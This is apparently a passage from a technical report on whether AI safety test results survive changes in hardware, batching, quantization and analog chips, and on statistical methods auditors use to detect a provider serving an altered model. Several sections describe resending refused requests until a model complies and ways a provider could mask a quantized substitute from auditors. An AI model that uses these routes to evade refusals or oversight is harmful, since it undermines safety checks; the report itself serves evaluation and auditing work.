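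For a change of format, the tester should give both versions the same prompts. Suppose $b$ of $n$ prompts change from compliance to refusal and $c$ change the other way. The shift in the refusal rate, and its standard error if there is no real shift, are

$$\text{shift} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

On the 400 jailbreak prompts, Kaya's 4-bit Llama stopped complying with 54 and started complying with 13. Its compliance rate therefore fell by 10.3 points, about five times the standard error of 2.0. If the same 67 flips had split 35 to 32, the shift would have been under a point and could easily have been due to chance. Kaya recommends also testing a copy that should behave like the original, such as an 8-bit one, to show how many labels change even when little change is expected.

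The same method is less useful for batching. At a flip rate of 0.16%, a test with 500 prompts would show no flips almost half the time, so passing it would prove little. Comparing texts is an easier first check. Banterhearts Research Lab suggests further monitoring if more than 15% of texts change, because that level was associated with safety flip rates above about 1% in Study B. A developer can also use batch-invariant kernels, which are somewhat slower but make these checks unnecessary.

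Capability controls help explain why safety answers change. If safety and capability answers change equally often, the stack is probably disturbing all text rather than weakening refusals in particular. But instructions for a weapon are just as dangerous when the model's answers to science questions change too. The comparison also requires safety and capability answers to be scored equally reliably. In Study A, errors in recognizing refusals may have created most of the apparent difference between safety and capability.

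The results of an exact-stack test also go out of date quickly on a busy service, because the batch size changes from minute to minute and software updates replace kernels. A developer can test a range of batch sizes and repeat the test after each update, but an outside tester usually doesn't know when the batch size or software has changed.

### When a rare flip matters

Flips caused by batching hardly affect an ordinary refusal rate. With 1,000 prompts, a flip rate of 0.16% and flips equally likely in either direction, the refusal rate would typically move by 0.13 points. That is well below the standard error from the choice of prompts, which is about 0.7 points when the model refuses 95% of them. At the 2% to 6% disagreement implied by Larsen's figures, the refusal rate would typically move by 0.4 to 0.8 points, which is not negligible.

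When a safety test has a pass-or-fail threshold, one flip can change the decision. Suppose a company will release a model only if it gives at most 10 unsafe answers to 1,000 prompts, and the model gives exactly 10. At Kadadekar's rate, again assuming flips are equally likely in each direction, the model would fail a rerun about a third of the time. A model with four unsafe answers would almost certainly pass both times. The company could require a wider margin, or average several runs whenever a result is close to the limit.

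A claim of zero failures is more fragile, because a single harmful answer disproves it. If 0.08% of refusals turned into harmful answers on a rerun, a model with a perfect score on 1,000 prompts would have a 55% chance of losing that score. The chance would be smaller if the prompts were far from the model's boundary between refusing and answering, as they may be. In any case, a perfect score on one run of 1,000 prompts is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

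Flips are rare, but a service that received a million harmful requests a day would give about 1,600 verdicts that differed from those the same requests would have received if processed alone. If the flips went equally often in both directions, the total number of harmful answers would stay about the same, but different prompts would succeed. This matters to an investigator trying to reproduce a particular success.

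A persistent user can also resend a request until the answer changes. Larsen saw at least one fully compliant answer for 454 combinations of prompt and model, and for 69% of these the expected number of attempts needed to get one was five or fewer. Most of this variation comes from sampling, since three quarters of the answers used temperatures above zero. Greedy decoding would remove the sampling, but on ordinary kernels a borderline request could still get a different answer when the server's load changed.

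## Whether a safety result from one analog chip holds for another

Two analog chips loaded with the same weights file run slightly different models, because each chip stores the weights with its own errors. A refusal rate measured on one chip may therefore not hold for another, depending on how much the rate varies between chips.

### What each kind of noise does to a test

Suppose "Sorry" scores slightly higher than "Sure" when the model answers the request about the neighbour's wifi on an exact machine. Read noise changes the gap a little on every run, so an analog chip might refuse 95 times out of 100. A tester can estimate this refusal rate by repeating the prompt, and the estimate should hold for any chip with the same stored weights and level of read noise.

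Programming noise changes the lead once, when the chip's owner writes the weights. The model may then refuse every time on one chip and comply every time on another. A hundred repeats on the first chip would give a hundred refusals, which is accurate for that chip but would mislead anyone who applied the result to the second.

Drift changes the margin between refusing and complying over days and months, so a chip that refused a request in January may comply with it in June. A safety result from a drifting chip therefore needs an expiry date, counted from the day the weights were written to the chip rather than the test date.

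Rewriting the weights undoes the drift but introduces new programming errors, so the owner has to repeat the safety test after each rewrite as if the chip were new. A tester with only one chip can also use rewriting to study programming noise. According to Büchel and colleagues, the writing process already corrects for most of the permanent differences between devices. Writing the same weights ten times and testing after each write should therefore show most of the variation that programming noise causes. It would miss errors that persist across rewrites, such as those from a badly calibrated converter.

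### More chips or more repeats

Suppose a model's refusal rate on a fixed set of prompts averages 90% over all the chips in a production run. The rates of individual chips have a standard deviation $\tau$ of 2.5 points around that average, and read noise moves the result of any single run by about $\rho$ = 1 point. If a tester runs the prompts $K$ times on each of $M$ chips, the standard error of the estimated average is

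$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{M} + \frac{\rho^2}{MK}}$$

| Chips | Runs per chip | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.69 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 2.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.27 |

Repeating runs on one chip shrinks only the second term, so a hundred runs give barely less error than one, and no number of runs could bring the error below 2.5 points. Running the test once on each of ten chips gives a third of the error of those hundred runs, with a tenth as many runs. The single-chip result also looks much more precise than it is, because a hundred runs that scatter by 1 point give an apparent standard error of 0.1 points, a twenty-fifth of the true one.

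Testing more chips improves the estimate of the average refusal rate but doesn't reduce the variation between chips. Someone who buys one chip could still get a refusal rate 5 points below the average. If every chip must refuse at least 85% of the prompts, the test needs to estimate the share of chips that fall short. The calculation is the same as for a safety test with no failures, with chips in place of prompts. If all ten chips tested pass, up to 26% of the production run could still fail (at 95% confidence). To bring that limit below 5%, 59 chips must be tested and all must pass. A manufacturer could instead test every chip before sale, but would have to test again after each rewrite of the weights and as the weights drift.

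### Refusal rates on simulated chips

Büchel and colleagues measured how much refusals vary between simulated chips, using Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the ordinary models with versions that they had retrained to tolerate noise. The retraining had three parts:

1. The original model generated 20 billion tokens of text, because its own training data was not available.
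2. A copy learned to reproduce the original's token probabilities on this text, while random noise disturbed the copy's weights on every pass.
3. After each update, the software clipped any weight that was more than a few standard deviations from zero.

In a comparison on Phi-3-mini, clipping raised the average score on a noisy chip by 2.5 points, and adding noise during training raised it by another 0.5.

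Büchel and colleagues tested the models by adding programming noise to the weights, using the noise model from the 64-core phase-change chip. They used ten random seeds, each representing one newly programmed chip. Over nine tests of knowledge and reasoning, the noise lowered the ordinary Phi-3-mini's average score from 70.0% to 62.0%. The retrained version fell only from 68.4% to 66.2%, even though its simulation also included rounding in the converters.

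Retraining reduced the spread between chips even more than it reduced the drop in score. On GSM8K, the ordinary model's score fell from 79.9% to 58.5% with a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so two chips would typically differ by about 11 points on the same problems. The retrained model's score fell from 76.2% to 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

The safety test was XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that sound harmful, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" GPT-4 judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of requests refused, with the standard deviation over the ten seeds.

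| Model | Harmful, no noise | Harmful, with noise | Harmless, no noise | Harmless, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, ordinary | 82.0 | 73.3 ± 6.7 | 18.4 | 11.4 ± 4.4 |
| Phi-3-mini, retrained | 81.5 | 80.7 ± 2.5 | 16.0 | 16.5 ± 3.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary | 77.0 | 79.1 ± 8.7 | 8.0 | 11.4 ± 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, retrained | 88.5 | 87.5 ± 2.4 | 16.4 | 16.7 ± 4.3 |

Noise made the ordinary Phi-3-mini refuse fewer harmful requests. The noisy model seems to have become more willing to answer. Garbled text could in principle explain some of the drop, since only a full refusal counted as refusing a harmful request. But a garbled answer to a harmless request would have counted as a refusal, and refusals of harmless requests fell too.

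The ordinary Llama's average refusal rate hardly changed, but the rate varied widely from chip to chip. Kaya's randomly perturbed copies of a larger Llama model behaved similarly.

Büchel and colleagues say that their retrained models tend to become more careful. Llama did, but because of the retraining rather than the noise. Even on an exact machine, the retrained Llama refuses more harmful requests than the original and twice as many harmless ones. A refusal rate measured on the original model would therefore not have applied to the retrained one, whatever hardware it ran on.

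These figures allow a rough forecast for an eleventh simulated chip. If refusal rates follow a bell curve, the chip has a 95% chance of refusing between 57% and 89% of the harmful requests when running the ordinary Phi-3-mini, and between 75% and 87% when running the retrained version. The second range is narrow enough to be useful to a regulator, but the first is too wide to help much.

The spread also suggests that a chip's errors push many verdicts in the same direction. If programming noise changed the verdict on each of the 200 harmful prompts independently, the rate would vary between chips by at most about 3 points. The ordinary models varied by 6.7 and 8.7 points, so some simulated chips were more permissive in general, and using more prompts would not average out that difference. The retrained models varied by 2.5 and 2.4 points, which is about what independent changes would produce,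 and some of those changes may come from the judge. On harmless requests, though, the retrained Llama varied more than independent changes would explain.

A third version of Phi-3-mini was trained only to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Noise lowered its average accuracy by 5 points, but it still refused 82.0% of harmful requests, down from 84.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.3. The same errors can affect accuracy and refusals differently, so a manufacturer can't use an accuracy test to certify a chip's safety.

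### One-time and recurring noise on a real chip

In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran a small image classifier on the 64-core chip itself. The chip holds about 4.2 million weights, so Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, would fill roughly 900 of them. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten classes with an accuracy of 88.4% in FP32 and 84.3% on the chip. A simulation of the chip gave 84.9%, so it predicted the average loss of accuracy quite well for this network.

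Lammie and colleagues then used the simulation to compare noise from writing the weights, which occurs once, with noise that recurs during operation. They adjusted each type until it lowered accuracy by 5 or 10 points and repeated the test 1,000 times. At about the same strength, both types had the same average effect, but scores varied more between repetitions with one-time noise.

This is because the simulation redrew recurring noise for each small batch of images, so each pass through the test set averaged over many draws, some harmful and some harmless. It drew one-time noise only once per repetition and applied that draw to every image.

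Two chip designs could therefore have the same average refusal rate but need different safety testing, and reporting only the average would hide the difference. If the noise is mostly recurring, every chip has nearly the same refusal rate, and each user occasionally gets a harmful answer by chance. If it is mostly one-time, some chips are consistently worse than others, and the owner of a bad chip repeatedly gets harmful answers to the same requests.

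### Whether noise protects against attacks

Lammie and colleagues mainly studied adversarial inputs, which an attacker alters slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. They measured the share of correctly classified images that the network misclassified after an attack. One of their three attacks used gradients, which measure how changing each pixel affects the output. The other two tried changes and kept those that helped. All three succeeded most often on the FP32 network, less often on a simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights, and least often on the analog chip.

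Randomness can make a network look more secure than it is, because noise in the output makes it harder for an attacker to tell which changes are working. The attacks without gradients also did worse, which is some evidence of real resistance, but those attacks compare outputs too, and noise makes the comparisons less reliable.

In a more demanding test, the attacker had full access to the chip. They estimated the weights actually stored on it by running 2,000 multiplications on each array, then built attacks using the chip's own outputs. These attacks worked better than those built on the simulation, though not as well as attacks on the digital chip. So part of the apparent resistance came from the attacker's imperfect knowledge of the chip. The experiment didn't include an attacker who averages many readings before choosing each change, which is the usual way to defeat a random defense.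 It shows that noise makes attacks harder, but not that a patient attacker with access to the chip would fail.

A safety tester who searches for weaknesses on a digital copy or a simulation, then tries the results on the analog chip, will probably underestimate how vulnerable the chip is. Lammie and colleagues also point out that attacks built for one chip are specific to it, so an attacker can't easily reuse them against thousands of others. By the same reasoning, a tester who fails to break one analog chip learns less about the others than they would if the chips were digital.

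None of these experiments tested jailbreaks. The only language test was a simulation of RoBERTa, a model with 125 million parameters, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and it showed the same extra resistance. A chatbot's user can also send a failed jailbreak again, and on a chip with read noise the noise differs on each attempt, so a later one may succeed.

### How long a result lasts

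Büchel and colleagues simulated a year of drift for two accuracy tests, with read noise and programming noise included, but did not repeat their refusal test with drift. The table shows Phi-3-mini's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Time since writing the weights | Ordinary model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.6% | 84.5% |
| 1 minute | 82.4% | 83.4% |
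| 1 hour | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| 1 day | 79.0% | 81.5% |
| 1 month | 72.7% | 76.8% |
| 1 year | 58.9% | 68.6% |

Drift in these devices is roughly proportional to the logarithm of time, so they change about as much between day 1 and day 10 as between day 10 and day 100. Even after a chip has settled for a few days, though, a model's accuracy on it can keep falling substantially. The ordinary model lost 6 points between the first day and the first month, then 14 more by the end of the year, although the second period is shorter on a logarithmic scale. Apparently, small errors have little effect on the model, but its accuracy falls faster as they grow.

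In a similar simulation by Lammie and colleagues, the image classifier lost 3.4 points in the first day and another 2.8 by the end of the week. An evaluation that takes several days could therefore begin and end on measurably different models. Testers can run the prompts in random order so that drift doesn't make the last category look less safe than the first. They should also report how much time passed between writing the weights to the chip and starting the test.

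These accuracy figures can't show how long a measured refusal rate stays valid, because noise affects accuracy and refusal rates differently. A tester would have to run the same prompts after an hour, a day, a week and a month, and stop relying on the original result once the refusal rate had changed by more than the test's users could accept.

### A language model on sixteen flash-memory chips

*Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) ran two much larger models partly on analog hardware, using a cluster of 16 chips that store weights in flash memory. The analog arrays handled only the multiplications in the linear layers, and digital hardware did everything else. On GSM8K, Llama-3 8B's score fell from 74.8% on digital hardware to 51.2% on the cluster, while the score of LLaDA, a diffusion language model of the same size, fell from 70.2% to 62.8%.

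LLaDA starts with a row of blanks and first fills in the positions where it is most confident, leaving the rest until it has more context, whereas Llama writes from left to right. Feng and colleagues argue that this delay protects LLaDA from noise, because a near tie between tokens often becomes a clear choice once the surrounding words are in place. To test this, they forced a small diffusion model to choose a token early or late. When they moved the choice from the first round to round 8, the divergence rate of the later text fell from 84% to 27%. Drawing new noise in every round gave no consistent advantage over keeping the same noise throughout, so the protection doesn't come from averaging the noise across rounds.

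Llama and LLaDA also differ in their training, and their prompts contained different numbers of worked examples. But diffusion models also lost less than conventional ones in two smaller pairs matched in scale and training, so the advantage is probably not specific to Llama and LLaDA.

The number of rounds also matters. LLaDA lost 40% of its digital score with 64 rounds but only 4% with 512, though each answer took nearly eight times as long. A safety report for such a model would have to state the number of rounds, because a provider who reduced it to save time could change how much the chip's errors affect the answers.

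The 16-chip cluster counts as one machine, because each chip holds a different part of the model. Feng and colleagues give no figure for how much the score would change on a second cluster or after the weights are rewritten. Each cluster would also have its own layout, because the software moves weights away from defective columns. Layout alone can change a score. When Büchel and colleagues divided the simulated weight matrices into smaller tiles, the ordinary Phi-3-mini's average score under noise rose by 1.8 points. Replacing one faulty chip in a cluster also changes part of the model, so it should prompt a new safety test.

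One of these experiments on physical chips tested image classification and the other tested school mathematics problems, so neither measured refusals. Büchel and colleagues did report refusal rates, but these came from simulations without read noise or drift. The three studies therefore provide only indirect evidence about whether a safety result from one physical analog chip would hold for another.

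### The parts of a model that noise damages most

If a few parts of a model cause most of the variation between chips, designers could run those parts on digital hardware and leave the rest analog. *Attention Under Attack* (Rahman and Qian, 2026) found that the parts of several language models most sensitive to noise were the multiplications that produce queries, keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to relate tokens. The feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, were less sensitive. Noise also did more damage in the later layers, where it scattered the model's attention.

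*ABNAT* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2027), a forthcoming conference paper, reports a similar pattern in a 12-layer image model. Noise changed the attention patterns only slightly in the first eight layers but sharply in the last four. Across noise settings, the average change in attention had a correlation of 0.96 with the loss of accuracy. Measuring attention might therefore be a quick way to screen a new chip before running a full test, though nobody has shown that it would predict refusals. The paper also found that a model trained to tolerate noise could give a confident answer while its attention was far from the original's. Such a model might look normal on familiar prompts but behave differently on unusual ones, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

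Some designs also store the keys and values of earlier tokens in analog memory. The chip must rewrite them for every request, so programming noise varies between runs on the same chip, and a tester can average over it by repeating the prompt. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Selective KV Cache Protection*, using a noise model based on measurements from hundreds of chips. Noise in the stored keys and values raised average perplexity over nine models from 11.1 to 33.9. The first and most recent tokens were the most vulnerable, and keeping their keys and values in digital memory lowered the average to 12.0.

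This arrangement reduces the variation without removing it. The chip still computes the protected keys and values with analog multiplications, so any fixed errors in its weights affect them.

### The worst chip in a production run

The average refusal rate across random chips is a poor guide to the rate on the worst one. If refusal rates follow a bell curve, the lowest of 1,000 chips should be slightly more than three standard deviations below the average. Based on the simulation by Büchel and colleagues, that chip would refuse about 52% of harmful requests when running the ordinary Phi-3-mini and about 73% when running the retrained version. The simulation's ten seeds are far too few to check whether the bell curve holds that far below the average.

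A safety result from one analog chip may well not hold for another, because some chips will be noisier than others and the loss in performance grows faster than the noise. When Büchel and colleagues multiplied the programming noise by 1.5, the ordinary Phi-3-mini's average score dropped to 50.1%, and doubling the noise reduced it to 33.6%. The retrained model still scored 63.2% and 58.1% at those noise levels. The image model in *ABNAT* failed more abruptly. Without noise training, its accuracy fell from 86% at a noise level of 0.05 to 64% at 0.10 and 10% at 0.15. A chip only moderately noisier than the ones tested could show a similarly sharp drop.

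Random simulation can also miss harmful patterns of error. A miscalibrated converter shifts a whole column in the same direction, which independent errors on each weight would almost never do. Kaya's experiments with compressed models suggest that this matters, because the effect on refusals depended on the pattern of the errors as well as their size. To find its worst case, a manufacturer would have to look for harmful patterns deliberately, for example by testing the chips that came closest to failing calibration.

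### Analog products in late 2026

Most of this is a future problem, because analog chips that can run a useful chatbot are only beginning to appear. TetraMem's MLX300 can hold only a very small language model.

EnCharge AI's EN100 chip is designed for larger models. Peddie (2026), in *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2*, reports that a single-chip laptop card has 32 GB of memory and a four-chip card has 128 GB. EnCharge announced the chip in May 2025 and has since filled one early-access round, but as of mid-November 2026 it had not announced any shipments or published a price or language-model benchmarks. Peddie estimates from the memory speed that one chip could produce at most about 10 tokens per second with a 7-billion-parameter model, and the four-chip card at most about 8 with a 70-billion-parameter model.

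The EN100 computes with switched capacitors rather than adjustable conductances. If its weights stay in ordinary digital memory until the chip needs them, as Peddie assumes, the slow drift of phase-change devices shouldn't affect them. Small differences between capacitors could still give each chip its own fixed errors. EnCharge says its capacitors are precise enough to solve the noise problem. A buyer could check this fairly easily by running the same few hundred harmful requests on several cards and comparing the refusals prompt by prompt.

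## Whether an auditor can tell arithmetic noise from a changed model

The owner of an analog card can rerun a safety test on that card, but most people use a language model through a company's service and have to trust that the company is serving the model that was tested. If an auditor finds that the served model behaves differently, the cause could be a different GPU or an undisclosed change to the model, such as heavier quantization. Both shift the logits a little, reverse some near ties between tokens and leave most of the text unchanged.

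Distinguishing arithmetic noise from a changed model matters for safety because batching altered well under 1% of verdicts in most of the models Kadadekar tested, while some compressed copies refused harmful requests far less often than the originals.

### The price of noise

Suppose the auditor scores each answer by how far it departs from what the original model would have produced. Honest scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the changed model raises the average score by $\Delta$. To catch the change 90% of the time, with false alarms for only 5% of honest services, the auditor needs about

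$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.282)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

independent answers, where 1.645 and 1.282 are the points on a bell curve that leave 5% and 10% in the tail. If the shift is a tenth of the standard deviation, $n$ is about 860. Doubling the noise quadruples this to about 3,400. The formula assumes that the auditor already knows the honest average. Estimating it from an equally large set of reference answers doubles the number needed from each side.

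Collecting more answers helps only if the noise averages out. If an honest service runs on a type of GPU that raises the average score by the same tenth of a standard deviation, the test would wrongly flag it 90% of the time after 860 answers, and more answers would make the error more likely. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which hardware an honest service may use and measure the scores it produces. The test will then miss any change that shifts the scores no more than the permitted hardware does.

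### Replaying an answer with the same random numbers

Two honest runs of a sampled model differ mostly because each draws its own random numbers. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, remove this source of variation. Many serving programs, including vLLM, sample a token by adding a random number to each logit and taking the highest total:

$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

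Here $z_i$ is a logit, $T$ the temperature and $g_i$ a draw from the Gumbel distribution, whose shape makes this equivalent to sampling with the usual probabilities. The seed determines every $g_i$, so if the provider and the auditor use the same seed and settings, only their logits can differ. The token-based version of the method, Token-DiFR, has five steps:

1. The provider generates an answer with a seed that the auditor knows.
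2. The auditor runs the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in one pass, which gives the logits at every position.
3. At each position, the auditor adds the same random numbers and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The score for that position is the highest total minus the total for the provider's token. If the tokens match, it is zero.
5. The auditor caps very large scores, averages over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

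Suppose "Sorry" has a total of 20.30 in the auditor's run and "Sure" has 20.25. If the provider's answer began with "Sure", the score is 0.05, which rounding could easily explain. If it began with a token whose total was 17, the score is 3.3, and rounding is a much less likely explanation. The rest of the comparison remains valid after an early token flip because the auditor computes each new set of logits from the provider's text.

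A single token is weak evidence of whether a model was changed. With Llama 3.1 8B, honest runs on other hardware matched the auditor's choice of token at about 99% of positions, and a 4-bit copy matched at 92%. The table shows how detection improved with more tokens for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models that Karvonen and colleagues tested. It reports the area under a curve of detections against false alarms, counting only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

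| Tokens checked | 4-bit weights | 8-bit stored keys and values | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's headline result, a score above 0.999 for 4-bit weights after 300 tokens, covers every threshold, including those with many false alarms. With the 1% limit on false alarms, the score is 0.977, which is still good. The method can clear a batch of answers, but not a single disputed refusal of twenty tokens, which is far too short to check alone.

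A second version, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal vectors instead of its tokens. Each vector has thousands of entries, so the provider compresses it to a few numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix that both sides know, then sends those numbers with the answer. The auditor does the same with the trusted copy and measures the distance between the two short vectors. The distance gives evidence even when the tokens match, and four tokens were enough to separate the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B perfectly. The method can't show that the model wrote the text, though, because a provider could write anything, run it through the right model and send the resulting numbers.

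### How much honest hardware can differ

Karvonen and colleagues counted several setups as honest: A100 and H200 GPUs, the model on one GPU or split across four, and two serving programs, vLLM and HuggingFace's. Pooling these setups barely affected detection for the two 8-billion-parameter models but affected it a great deal for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The temperature change that went undetected in the table became detectable within a few thousand tokens when the auditor and provider used the same hardware and software.

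The effect of mismatched hardware is clearest in the internal vectors. For the auditor to detect 8-bit storage of keys and values almost perfectly, the provider had to send 0.375 bytes per token when both used H200s. When the provider used an A100 and the auditor an H200, this rose to 30 bytes per token, 80 times as much.

With Qwen3-30B-A3B, an honest setup scored worse than a dishonest one. The original model in HuggingFace's software averaged 0.06, while the 4-bit copy in vLLM averaged 0.05, leaving out tokens that the sampling filters had excluded. Karvonen and colleagues dropped the HuggingFace runs from their main honest group for this model because including them would have meant tolerating differences as large as those from 8-bit storage. They leave it to users to decide whether such differences are acceptable. The reported detection rates for this model therefore depend partly on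 which software is counted as honest.

A provider could also try to hide its use of a 4-bit copy. A simpler test measures the average probability the trusted copy assigns to the provider's text, and the provider can defeat it by lowering the temperature until the average looks right. Token-DiFR still detected the 4-bit copy in this case, because the shared random numbers leave so few acceptable tokens. Using the 4-bit copy for only one request in ten is harder to detect. If the auditor averages over all requests, the shift is a tenth as large, and by the formula above the test needs about 100 times as many tokens. Scoring long answers separately would help.

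An auditor without seeds can ask for greedy answers, which need no random numbers. Karvonen and colleagues did this with five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, collecting about half a million tokens from each. Groq's scores were close to those of the original BF16 model. Silicon Flow advertised an 8-bit copy, and its scores were close to those of such a copy. Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more, probably in large part because they used an older prompt format, so a high divergence score doesn't prove quantization. Passing the test also proves little about sampled answers, since a dishonest provider could use the right model only at temperature zero.

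### Checking a model whose weights are secret

Token-DiFR needs a trusted copy of the weights, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, would do the checking on the provider's premises, inside a protected area of a processor that the provider can't tamper with. The provider divides the model's layers into blocks, records the values passed between them and sends the customer hashes of those values. The customer later picks a block to check. The protected processor recomputes the block's output $\hat y$ from the recorded input and accepts the recorded output $y$ if

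$$\frac{\lVert \hat y - y \rVert}{\lVert y \rVert} \le \tau$$

where $\tau$ is the tolerance. Recording the values added 4% to 15% to the response time of the two language models tested, and checking a block took between 6 and 27 seconds.

Jin and colleagues found no tolerance $\tau$ that worked reliably for answers generated in BF16. They searched for the smallest changes to the recorded values that would switch the model's prediction. In many setups, these changes were about as small as the differences between the GPU and the checking processor in honest runs, so a tolerance wide enough to accept those runs would also accept an attack. FP32 reduced the differences in honest runs by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, to well below the smallest successful attack, so Jin and colleagues recommend it as the minimum precision for checking answers. BF16 was good enough for checking training, because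 an attacker had to change the weights by far more than the rounding error.

An attacker would have to find the right changes before the user expected a reply. Jin and colleagues consider this difficult in practice but don't want to rely on it as a guarantee. Their remedy would require the public service itself to run in FP32, which would take much more compute.

Token-DiFR succeeded even though it also used BF16, because quantization disturbs every answer slightly, so its effect builds up over thousands of tokens while much of the rounding noise averages out. An attacker who wants to alter one answer, however, needs only one small change at a near tie, and averaging over other answers won't reveal it. BF16 noise is therefore manageable for an auditor looking for a systematically different model, but a serious problem for an investigator who needs to certify a single refusal. TAO's attack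 tests left a similar gap at near ties.

### Tests that need only the text

An auditor without seeds or internal records can still compare the service's answers with those of a local copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem: deciding whether two samples come from the same distribution. Their best test counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Apart from scaling, the distance between the service and the original is

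$$D = A_{\text{oo}} + A_{\text{ss}} - 2A_{\text{os}}$$

where $A_{\text{oo}}$ is the average number of matches between two answers from the original, $A_{\text{ss}}$ the average between two from the service, and $A_{\text{os}}$ the average between one from each. If pairs from the same source match at 12 of 50 positions and mixed pairs at only 10, $D$ is 12 + 12 - 20 = 4. For the same model, $D$ should be close to zero.

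With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked copies, at a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much worse at telling FP16 from FP32, which helps an auditor who accepts both as legitimate. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models. They flagged a service only if its answers differed from those of both the FP32 and the FP16 versions, and they flagged 11. The answers from one service's Llama-3 8B differed from the original model's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did. The test can't identify the cause of a difference, which could be quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling settings.

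*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service, which makes the audit harder for a provider to notice. The auditor runs the original model locally to generate 100 answers to the same prompt, then ranks the service's answer among them by how unlikely its tokens are under the original model. If the models are the same, each rank is equally likely, so over 100 prompts the ranks should be spread evenly. The same model on two types of GPU failed this test in only 6% to 9% of trials, close to the intended 5%. But the test also almost never detected 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, so its tolerance of hardware noise comes partly from low sensitivity. In the same trials, the earlier matching test flagged one service every time merely because the service's software dropped the space before each answer.

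*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses very short prompts for which the likeliest first tokens are nearly tied, so a service returns different ones even at temperature zero. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and the service then returns the same first token each time. With five such prompts and three answers to each, the method separated changed from unchanged models with a score of 0.9, against 0.61 for the next-best text-only method at the same cost. Checking a service every hour for a year would cost about $2.20 at GPT-4.1's prices.

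In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, Chauvin and colleagues found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public log confirmed one of them, in which the company replaced a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter model. The other seven could include changes of hardware or software, because the method relies on near ties, where rounding has the most effect. Chauvin and colleagues write that calibrating such sensitive tests against hardware noise is becoming critical. The method also detects only changes since monitoring began, so a provider that served a 4-bit copy from the first day would look stable.

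The method depends partly on the noise that makes auditing difficult. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the varying first tokens to coarse rounding and run-to-run nondeterminism. A service with batch-invariant kernels would probably return the same first token every time, so the auditor would have to raise the temperature slightly to find usable prompts.

### What counts as an honest difference

Honest services differ in more than their arithmetic, and the newest of these tests tries to allow for that. *API-TAIL* gives each answer a score for how surprising it is to the claimed model:

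$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$ (minus the logarithm of its probability), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of that surprisal if the model samples at temperature $T$. The auditor picks the value of $T$ that brings the average score closest to zero, which corrects for most of the effect of a provider's undocumented settings. A different model tends to produce individual answers with unusually high scores, so the auditor then counts the scores above 3. The auditor sets the limit on this count by running the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 configurations that an honest provider might use.

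The new test flagged each of 26 honest services in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the new test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The matching and rank tests, calibrated to accept the same range of honest configurations, never detected it in the main comparisons. But when the answers were long, the new test almost always missed one substitute, the previous release of the same Qwen model on its developer's own platform.

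*API-TAIL* includes 8-bit and 4-bit weights among its honest configurations. That is reasonable for a customer who mainly wants to know whether a provider is billing for the wrong model, but a safety auditor could not accept it, because some 4-bit copies refuse far fewer harmful requests. The rank test and Token-DiFR are both meant to detect 4-bit copies. Whether such a copy counts as noise or a changed model is therefore partly up to the auditor, who has to decide before setting a threshold. For a safety audit, a sensible rule would be to accept only the stacks on which the developer ran the safety tests and any others shown to give the same refusal rate.

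### When the reference itself varies

An auditor of an analog service has no single correct set of logits to compare against. Sampling can still be digital, so a shared seed would fix the random numbers, but chips loaded with the same weights file would produce different totals for each token. As with a tolerance on individual operators, a threshold wide enough to accept all of these chips could also accept a digital 4-bit copy of the model. None of the groups behind these tests tried them on analog hardware.

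An auditor could instead record each chip's answers or internal vectors just after the owner writes the weights, and use them as that chip's reference. Later runs on the chip would share the same programming noise, so if the model hadn't changed, any differences would come only from read noise and drift. The auditor would have to trust or supervise the writing of the weights, know which chip produced each answer, and make a new record whenever drift or a rewrite made the old one obsolete, which is a lot of record-keeping for a service with thousands of chips.

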